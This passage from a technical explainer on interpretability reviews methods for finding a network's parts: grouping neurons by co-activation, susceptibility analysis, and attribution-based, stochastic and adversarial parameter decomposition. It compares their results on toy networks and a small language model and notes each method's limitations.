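4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

No step lowers the score, but the procedure can stop at a division that is only locally best, so the result may depend on the starting point.

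The researchers compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, comparing IterD with the best of the five in each case. The scores are in millions. The accuracies are for a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) that assigned each of 1,400 new prompts to one of seven categories, such as coding, translation or ethics, using only each module's average activation.

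| Number of modules | Score, IterD | Score, best alternative | Accuracy, IterD | Accuracy, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The advantage in score mainly shows that the search works, because IterD maximises this score directly and the other methods don't. The accuracies are a fairer test. IterD came first for every model, every number of modules and both kinds of classifier, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The study also didn't include a comparison with random groups of neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy comes from the grouping.

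Yu and colleagues set the number of modules, $K$, by hand to 5, 10, 15 or 20. Adding modules lowers the score simply by making each module smaller, so the score can't be used to choose $K$. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a module for algorithmic programming at $K=10$ split at $K=20$ into modules such as "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, but it could equally be the same effect as feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, where the researcher's setting determines how fine the units are.

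The balance score also makes small mechanisms almost impossible to find. With 1,000 neurons and 100 prompts, two equal modules contain 25,000 neuron–prompt pairs each, so $B$ is 25,000. A division that isolates a mechanism of 10 neurons used on 10 prompts has a $B$ of about 200. That division would need an average activation 125 times as high to be chosen.

Finally, each neuron must belong to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues present this as a simplification that picks out a neuron's primary function, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. They contrast their "decoupled" modules with the heavily overlapping sets of neurons in earlier work, but this constraint would prevent overlap in any network.

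It is unclear whether the modules correspond to functions. To label them, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the prompts that activated each module most strongly. With five modules, one responded to short, direct requests and another to non-English text. These are kinds of input, and a network might process each kind with many largely unrelated mechanisms. The researchers report no ablations, so there is no evidence on whether removing a module damages the function it is named after.

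### Units that are active together without affecting one another

Suppose that neuron A counts the dates in a text, and neuron B, in the same layer, counts the Latin phrases. Their activations on four court rulings and four emails are:

| Text | A (dates) | B (Latin phrases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ruling 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ruling 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Ruling 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Email 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Email 2 | 2 | 0 |
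| Email 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Email 4 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.8, so a method based on co-activation would put them in a "legal" module, even though neither affects the other. They are active together because rulings contain many dates and Latin phrases. The correlation is zero within the rulings alone and within the emails alone.

A shuffled baseline would not expose the mistake. Randomly reordering B's activations would usually give a correlation much lower than 0.8, which is evidence that the correlation is real but not of what causes it. The direct check is to set A to zero, run the texts again and see whether B changes, but here B can't change because neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another. If ablation is impractical, the researcher can look for texts where A and B don't activate together, such as emails full of dates, or recompute the correlation within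 each kind of text, though this requires knowing which kinds matter. A and B might still belong together if a later neuron uses both to recognise legal text, so their downstream effects are also worth checking.

Attention heads in the same transformer layer always share a cause, because they all read the same residual stream. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, call this the common-input confound. They measured each head's activity at every token as the length of the vector it adds to the stream. To reduce the confound, they removed the part of each head's activity that could be predicted from the overall size of the stream, then correlated what remained between heads.

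A good deal of shared input remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, each set of four heads shares some of the weights it uses to read the residual stream. Correlations between heads in the same layer had an average strength of 0.36 within these sets and 0.18 across them. Heads in the same layer can't influence one another, so none of this correlation comes from communication between them.

Correlated activity can still be a useful clue. Li and colleagues grouped the 144 heads of GPT-2 small using ordinary text, then compared the groups with a circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers had found through interventions. The circuit chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and its heads have seven roles. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the agreement between groups and roles was 0.37 with the correction and 0.41 without it. It was 0.05 for a network with random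 weights, and about 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the roles among the 26 heads. The groups therefore contain information about the circuit, but far too little to reconstruct it.

The same study compared activity with weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, it measured how closely the directions the earlier head writes to align with those the later head reads from. Across all of GPT-2 small, the correlation between this alignment and the pair's correlation in activity was −0.03. For Pythia-160M, a model of the same shape, it was 0.00. It was higher in parts of the networks, reaching 0.40 in Pythia's early layers. Grouping heads by weights will therefore often produce different groups from grouping them by activity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither method shows which connections a model uses on a given input.

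### Responses to small changes in the training data

A researcher can go beyond co-activation by disturbing the network and grouping the parts that respond alike. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturb the training data, asking how a part of the network would respond to slightly more legal text, for example, or slightly more of a particular token in a particular context. They call this response a susceptibility, by analogy with how a material responds to a magnetic field.

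The part is usually an attention head $C$. To measure its state, imagine freezing every other weight and letting the head's own weights wander near their trained values, with settings that raise the loss less likely than those that don't. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss at each setting. Its average describes how tightly the training data constrain the head. If $t$ is the share of new data in the mix, the susceptibility is

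$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\langle \phi_C\rangle_t\,\Big|_{t=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \Delta L).$$

The angle brackets denote the average over the sampled weights, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling penalizes weights with higher loss, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The second equality makes the method practical because it removes the need to retrain on the altered data. Instead, one can sample many slightly different versions of the trained network, by taking gradient steps with added noise, and measure how the two losses vary together.

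For a single token, $\Delta L$ is the loss on that token minus the average loss. If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, the head probably helps to predict the token, and its susceptibility minus the head's average is negative. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token. Co-activation can't distinguish these cases, since a head may be equally active when it promotes a token and when it suppresses one.

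Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no feedforward blocks. They built a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each of many thousands of tokens and a column for each head, and applied principal component analysis to each matrix. The first component, in which all heads respond similarly, accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. This component seems to reflect the division of text into words.

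The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads that earlier work had identified as the model's induction circuit from the other eleven. The five had positive values, and the others had negative ones. The induction circuit continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text, for instance by predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" has already occurred. The tokens at the component's negative end were mostly repeated sequences, which the induction circuit tends to promote and the other heads tend to suppress. The circuit also stood out in three more models trained from different random starting points.

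This is a good result for a method that was given no information about induction. But it was checked against a known answer, and someone who didn't know that answer might well have ignored a component that explains less than 2% of the variance. The units were also fixed in advance as whole heads. And two heads with similar susceptibilities respond to the same patterns in the data, which could happen without information passing between them.

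Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after ablating the head, for the two heads and two datasets they plotted, so susceptibilities are not a substitute for ablation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. Noise would also show no correlation, but it would not pick out the induction circuit in four separate models, as susceptibilities did. They name sampling quality as the main limitation, since the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. Each component also needs its own samples. Covering all 384 heads in a single snapshot cost about \$2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and \$5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

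In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Pythia-14M, and grouped the rows of the matrix instead of the columns. They found 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in context, and most of the clusters had a clear theme. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics fell into different clusters. About half the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a related model. The clusters also remained coherent when they recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although clustering those models directly gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Each cluster contains tokens that the network treats alike, so the clusters show which distinctions the network makes but don't identify the parts of the network that make them.

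Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the link between data and heads by retraining the small model with different weights on the tokens at the negative end of the second component. Setting the weight to zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling it made them form sooner, and models with quadrupled weight often had three induction heads, while ordinary models typically had one. One would expect removing repeated sequences from training to hinder induction, but Wang and Murfet had used the component to choose the tokens.

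Small transformers can learn to classify strings of brackets either by checking that the brackets nest properly or just by counting them. In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design extra training examples that should make the counting solution more complex and therefore less likely. The examples did shift the models towards nesting, but by making the nesting solution simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction failed because the theory describes infinitesimal changes in the data, and theirs were larger.

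Others have since applied the method to new problems. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses it to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies it to networks trained on physical data instead of language. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that because susceptibilities come from sampling around one set of trained weights, they don't show how much the response would vary if training continued several times from the same point.

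## Splitting the weights into components used on few inputs

Grouping methods take their units as given. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original, and looks for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. Take the 2×2 identity matrix, which copies two numbers unchanged. It is the sum of two pieces along the axes,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

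or, equally, of two pieces along the diagonals,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four pieces have rank one, so each measures its input along one direction and writes the result along one direction. Suppose every input lies on one of the axes, such as (3,0) or (0,2). For (3,0), one axis piece returns (3,0) and the other returns zero, so the network needs only the first. The diagonal pieces return (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), so the network needs both. The axis split is therefore better for these inputs, while the diagonal split is better for inputs on the diagonals. If inputs can lie anywhere in the plane, both splits need two pieces almost every time, and it makes more sense to treat the whole matrix as one part. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a method that uses only the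 weights could not tell the cases apart.

The same idea finds the paths in the two-path network, which no grouping of its neurons could do. The weights into its hidden layer are the sum of a piece that reads only $x_1$ and a piece that reads only $x_2$:

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

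If there is usually only one non-zero input, the network usually needs only one of these pieces, and there is no need to rotate the hidden layer first.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

To treat a whole network this way, we can list all its weights in one long vector $\theta$. A parameter component $P_c$ is a vector of the same length, and the components must add up to $\theta$, so $\theta=\sum_c P_c$. A component can involve many neurons in several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first of the three methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over several layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that a single direction in weight space implements the fact. Deleting that direction should not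 change the network's output on inputs that don't use the fact.

The method adjusts a set of components to meet three objectives. First, their sum should equal the network's weights. Second, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the output on each input. To pick these few, the method uses gradients to compute an attribution score for each component and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring ones, where $k$ is a setting. It then runs the network with only their sum as its weights. Third, each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices should have low rank and occupy few layers. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero singular values, so the method penalises their size.

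Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose parts they believed they knew. One squeezes five inputs into two numbers and then recovers them:

$$\hat x=\max(0,\ W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b).$$

Few inputs are active at a time, so the network can store them in superposition. Column $c$ of $W$ is the direction that stores input $c$, and the network uses it only when that input is active. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, cannot find these five matrices because it returns at most two pieces here, the rank of $W$.

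The method found all five. The cosine similarity between each true column and its best match averaged 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. But the recovered columns were only 0.89 times as long as the true ones, probably because the simplicity penalty conflicted with the other objectives. This small network also needed a special adjustment that did not help elsewhere.

A harder toy network has 100 inputs but only 50 neurons, and has to output $x_i+\max(0,x_i)$ for each input. It uses several neurons to compute each input's function, and each neuron helps compute several functions. The method found a component for each function. To check this, the researchers deleted half of the components at a time. The output changed little if they kept the component for the active input, and a lot if they deleted it. But some components also computed part of a second function, and this was more common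 in a version with the neurons in two layers.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

The first method had three faults that made it impractical for larger networks. Every component took as much memory as the whole network. The results depended heavily on $k$, and for a real network nobody knows in advance how many components an input should need. Gradient-based estimates of the effect of deleting a component are also often wrong, as they were for the XOR network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the parts of the method responsible for these faults.

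To save memory, they split each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}.$$

Subcomponent $c$ measures the incoming activations along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. In the network with 100 functions, the matrix that feeds the neurons has 50,000 entries, but each rank-one subcomponent of it can be specified with 1,050 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition.

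The method replaces $k$ and the attribution scores with a learned causal importance $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input $x$. This value is the smallest factor by which one can scale the subcomponent without changing the output. For example, a value of 0.3 means that one can scale it to anywhere between 30% and 100% of its size, and a value of 0 means that one can also delete it entirely. A very small network for each subcomponent predicts the value from how strongly the activations point along $v_c$. The method tests these predictions by multiplying every subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, running the network, and comparing the output with the original. A penalty keeps the importances as low as this comparison allows.

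The table compares the two methods. The first number in each pair is the average cosine similarity with the true columns, and the second is the average length relative to them.

| Toy network | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs stored in 2 dimensions | 0.998; 0.89 | 1.000; 0.99 |
| 40 inputs stored in 10 dimensions | 0.996; 0.94 | 1.000; 1.01 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | Did not find the true parts | 1.000; 0.99 |
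| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | No score reported | 1.000; 1.03 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | One component per function, some mixed | One input piece per function |
| The same with two layers | More mixed components | One input piece per function |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | One input piece per function |

The penalty applies to the importances, not the size of the pieces, so the recovered columns no longer shrink. The results for two and three layers still depended on the random starting point.

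Some of the networks have an identity matrix added in the middle, which copies the stored numbers unchanged. They test whether the number of pieces a method finds depends on how many the researcher allows. A transcoder with more features can keep dividing such a layer into finer features, one for each kind of input. Stochastic decomposition was allowed 20 subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix, but it used only two and left the rest near zero. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, so extra ones would have to cancel out. The particular two it finds have no significance, since the network needs both on nearly every input.

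The toy networks were not quite as well understood as this comparison implies. In the network with 100 functions, the attribution-based method also split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, and Braun and colleagues accepted this as correct. The stochastic method instead found 50 pieces that are nearly always active together, so they form a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they had been unsure which answer was right, and now attribute the earlier one to a poor choice of $k$. But with a high enough importance penalty, the stochastic method also split this matrix into roughly one piece per function. They later found that this split was largely a side effect of letting the multipliers fall below zero, which strengthens the case for a single part. Still, they used the stochastic method to decide what the true parts were, so this matrix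 is not an independent test of it.

There is also some doubt about what the network computes. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network mixes its inputs in a way its designers had not intended. The network's advantage over one that handles only 50 of the functions grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when they removed the mixing. The decomposition may still describe the weights correctly, but this finding makes the example weaker evidence that the method can separate more genuine computations than the network has neurons.

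### Why the unneeded parts must be removable in every combination

Suppose a network's output is 5, with component A adding 1 and component B subtracting 1. Removing both leaves the output at 5, but removing only A gives 4 and removing only B gives 6. Testing only the removal of both together would make both seem unneeded. Parameter decomposition therefore requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded components is removed, so it counts both A and B as important here.

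The rule also has to cover partial removal. For the input (1,1), the XOR network's correct output is 0. Setting all its input weights to zero also gives 0, which would suggest that the network doesn't need them. But halving them gives $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$, so the output is 1.

Without this rule, a decomposition could appear to succeed without explaining the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. For each training input, someone invents a component that produces the right output and marks it as important only on that input. One more component, marked as important on no input, makes up the difference between the sum of these components and the real weights. All the components then add up to the network's weights, and each input needs only one of them, but they form a lookup table that could be made without looking inside the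 network. The stricter rule excludes this decomposition because leaving some of the other components switched on would ruin the output.

The rule also lets a researcher combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on $x_1$ and another explains it on $x_2$, then running the network with both sets should give roughly the right output on both inputs, because the components added for one input should barely change the output on the other. A researcher could then combine explanations of single inputs to explain a more general behavior, such as how a model closes brackets.

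No one can test every combination, and random ones can miss the worst cases. Suppose there are 100 pairs like A and B, and the method wrongly treats them all as unneeded. If it multiplies each component by an independent random number between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 4. Keeping every A and deleting every B moves it by 100. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when decompositions were trained only with random multipliers, some combinations were much worse than the random ones. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, therefore also searches for harmful combinations.

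The search can be too strict. Suppose that 100 inactive mechanisms each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Together they usually change it by about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that deletes only the negative contributions raises the change to about 0.5, but this comes from noise on one input, not a fault in the decomposition. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same multipliers for a whole batch of texts, so it must find combinations that do damage on many of them. They have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough, but suggest asking which deletions someone would realistically want to make. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology, and deleting the relevant components should leave its other abilities intact.

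### The objective of the 2026 method

VPD adds a remainder $\Delta$ to each weight matrix, so that the pieces always sum exactly to the original:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}+\Delta.$$

For each token position $x$ in a text, it replaces this matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}+m_\Delta\,\Delta,\qquad m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

where each mask $m_c$ is a multiplier and $r_c$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the mask is 1 whatever the value of $r_c$. If the importance is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder's importance is always 0, so $m_\Delta$ can also take any value in this range.

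Training minimises a sum of five terms:

$$\beta_1 L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2 L_{\text{rand}}+\frac{\beta_3}{N}\sum_{x,c}g_c(x)^p+\frac{\beta_4}{N}\sum_{x,c}g_c(x)^p\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{x'}g_c(x')^p\Big)+\beta_5\,\overline{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of token positions in the batch, and the coefficients $\beta$ set how much each term counts.

**Masked reconstruction.** $L_{\text{rand}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$ measure how far the masked network's predictions are from the original's. For $L_{\text{rand}}$, the method draws every $r_c$ at random. For $L_{\text{adv}}$, it adjusts them by gradient ascent to maximize this difference. Restarting the search on every batch would take too much computation, so during training the method carries the values of $r_c$ over between batches and takes three ascent steps on each. The adversarial term guards against the worst combinations of $r_c$, while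 the random term keeps training from stalling early and makes it account for average performance.

The third term, **importance minimality**, penalises high importances. With a small $p$ it comes close to counting the subcomponents that each position needs, but a large $p$ makes training easier, so the method gradually lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4. A single transformer now predicts all the importances from the activations in every layer, since a subcomponent's importance can depend on what happens elsewhere in the network. The method does not set the masks equal to the importances, because training could then reach almost perfect reconstruction by tuning the importances, without capturing more of the network's computation.

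**Frequency penalty.** The fourth term makes a subcomponent more expensive per use the more often the network needs it. It addresses a fault in the third term that a construction called "ping pong" superposition brings out. Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, designed networks that hold many small circuits but use exactly one of them at a time. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 circuits fit into layers of only 21 neurons, and groups of eight share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. For two circuits that write in the same direction $u$,

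$$u v_1^{\mathsf T}+u v_2^{\mathsf T}=u\,(v_1+v_2)^{\mathsf T},$$

so their sum also has rank one. In the same way, eight rank-one pieces can replace the 64 in a matrix, and each input still needs only one piece.

If each circuit is important on 100 inputs, the third term is 6,400 before scaling, whether the circuits are merged or separate. The fourth term is about 61,700 for the eight merged pieces and 42,600 for the 64 separate ones, so it favours separate circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this fault in subcomponents that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations pointed along $v_c$ or against it. They chose the logarithm largely by trial and error. Their theoretical argument is that an error in a frequently used piece does more damage, so it takes more bits to describe that piece accurately enough.

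**Remainder.** The last term is the mean squared entry of $\Delta$. The masks should already prevent $\Delta$ from doing anything important, but $\Delta$ can have any rank and could otherwise hide a complicated mechanism, so this term is a safeguard.

Someone applying the method to a new model will probably spend most time tuning $\beta_3$ and the learning rates for training and for the adversary. If $\beta_3$ is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with $\beta_4$ at half of $\beta_3$ and providing up to about twice as many subcomponents as the network turns out to use. They judge a decomposition mainly by its error under an adversary started from scratch and by the average number of subcomponents needed at each position. That number should be well below the rank of the original matrices.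 They used toy networks during development but report their main results on a small language model, so there are no VPD scores to compare with those in the table above.

### Assembling subcomponents into components

A mechanism may have a rank above one or involve several matrices, so someone has to decide which subcomponents belong together. In the toy networks this was obvious. For other cases, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping with the shortest description, using the cost

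$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of token positions where at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. At each of these positions, identifying the group takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The other term is the description length of the group's weights, and the researcher sets $\alpha$ to control how much it counts.

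Merging two subcomponents that the network always needs together saves bits, because one label then does the work of two. Merging two that it never needs together adds to the cost, because every use of one now brings in the other's weights as well. For two equally common subcomponents, merging pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the share of one's uses in which the network also needs the other. With 1,024 groups and $\alpha=5$, it pays when $q$ is above a half. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and keeps merging pairs, choosing at random among the cheapest few merges so that it doesn't get stuck. Once everything is in one group, it goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the cost.

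This step is the least developed. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The algorithm checks only whether subcomponents matter at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism that connects two words. Like grouping neurons by co-activation, it can also merge subcomponents that are often important together but don't affect each other.

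Grouping subcomponents after the split also makes the earlier test stricter than it should be. If A and B from the example above belong to one component, a fair test would only remove them together. VPD tests subcomponents separately, so it treats both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could form the groups during training.

### Local loss landscape decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split gradients instead of weights. They run the network on an input $x_i$, take its output on another randomly chosen input as a reference $y_r$, and compute

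$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs. This gradient describes how small changes to each weight would move the output towards the reference or away from it. The method then learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to rebuild the gradient for any pair. If an input doesn't use some mechanism, changing that mechanism's weights has no effect on the output, so its direction should not appear in the gradient.

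In the network that stores five inputs in two dimensions, the method found one direction per input, nearly parallel to the true ones, but the rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this to interference between inputs that are active together. Another network had ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs. Each output was a weighted sum of the inputs, so the parts had to share weights. The error was 6.4%, and the weights recovered from the parts closely matched the true weights in the sums ($r^2=0.92$). In a third network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five. The method could use up to eight parts. It found one for each of the six groups and left two unused.

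Their hardest case was a network with four hidden layers that squares each of five input numbers. The method found a part for each number, but with an error of 32%. Much of this error probably came from the sparsity setting, which the researchers kept the same throughout. With five parts, it allowed an average of only half a part per input. Moving the weights along one part's direction mainly changed the matching output, though large moves also affected the others. They also tried the method on one attention block of a small language model. Most of the 100 parts had a recognisable use, such as completing common phrases, but the error was 40%.

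These directions are harder to interpret as parts of the network because they don't add up to its weights. A direction and its opposite are equally valid, so there is no definite amount to subtract when removing a part. The method also relies on gradients, which describe only small changes. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that this works as well as it does because large networks have more parameters than they need, and that it could fail if networks were trained differently. VPD actually removes parts to test them, which gives stronger evidence but takes much more work.

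### What the methods still assume

All three parameter decomposition methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms' weights. Weights can always be split into a sum, but the split may not be informative. Both weight matrices of the XOR network have rank one, so a method can leave each of them whole and satisfy every requirement. This explains almost nothing about how the network computes XOR, which depends on the neurons' thresholds. In a larger network, two components can feed the same neuron, and the effect of one then depends on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. They have studied how subcomponents interact at neurons only in a preliminary way.

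The stochastic and adversarial methods also assume that rank-one pieces of single matrices are good building blocks. A mechanism of rank 50 appears as 50 pieces with no individual meaning, and one that spans several layers is split into fragments, so recovering either one depends on the clustering step. The requirements don't guarantee a unique answer either. Decompositions of the same language model from different random starting points differ considerably, and Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally faithful ones.

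The most important assumption is that each component is used on few inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two-path network are never zero, these methods do not favor the true paths over any other split into two, even though the paths never interact.

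## Applying weight decomposition to a language model and checking the result

The adversarial method (VPD) was the first to split the weights of a complete language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer transformer that they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The model has 67 million parameters, of which 28 million are in the 24 matrices they decomposed, six in each layer. The query and key matrices determine which positions the attention heads read from, and the value and output matrices determine what the heads copy. The other two matrices lead into and out of the feedforward neurons. The researchers did not decompose the remaining parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back.

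The decomposition started with 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The average token position needed 205 of them, or about 2%. That is eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. Written out as pairs of vectors, 205 subcomponents contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the numbers in the matrices.

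The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. The run processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. The transformer that predicts the importances has roughly 400 million weights in its main layers, more than ten times the number in the matrices it helps to split.

### Reading the loss

One check is whether the subcomponents still predict text as well as the original model. The result depends on what happens to the ones the method marks as unneeded.

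| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones partly on, at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

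The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached each loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 lowers that share by 18 percentage points.

The score with every subcomponent on shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights, even without the remainder. A split into arbitrary pieces could also pass this test. Testing with random masks is more demanding, but it leaves the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average, so the weights stay fairly close to the original.

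Switching off the unneeded subcomponents tests whether the rest are enough on their own. This raises the loss by 0.23, and the model predicts about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. The decomposition therefore captures most of the model's predictive ability but misses much of the improvement from later in training. However, subcomponents with an importance below 0.1 contribute almost nothing, so a researcher can ignore them when working out what each piece does.

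Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 that recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer. Their own figure covers all the layers, but the comparison is only rough because the two models differ so much in size and training.

### Robustness to an adversary

Random masks can miss the most damaging combinations, so the researchers also tested the finished decomposition against a new adversary. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the adversary could move the predictions from the original model's.

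| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model typically gives the original model's likely next tokens a bit less than half their original probability, though the text it generates is not complete nonsense. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps the masked model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, because it puts high probability on the wrong tokens.

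The researchers don't require complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary can exploit harmless noise. If a decomposition only has to withstand realistic ablations, a failure that takes 160 steps of deliberate search to find may not matter.

Still, the adversary used the same settings across a batch of 128 texts, so noise on a single text is unlikely to explain the failure. Applying those settings to new texts would show whether they exploit a general fault. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness and suspect that much more is possible. They also don't know whether the decomposition is already robust enough to combine explanations of single predictions into an account of the whole model.

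### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders replace only the feedforward blocks, so the researchers compared them with VPD on those blocks. They used per-layer transcoders, which imitate one block each, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers. With all four blocks replaced, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active pieces. This held whether the researchers counted pieces per matrix, pieces per block or active parameters.

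But VPD was trained to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match the output of each block. VPD's advantage disappeared when transcoders were also trained on the final predictions.

The result depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations ("clean" input) or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The researchers could also replace just one block at a time. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

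| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean input |
| Transcoders trained one block at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one pattern of errors instead of imitating the blocks faithfully. That is a good explanation for the large failures, but VPD's training masks a random selection of matrices at each step, so VPD was trained under conditions similar to all three tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three would be a fairer comparison.

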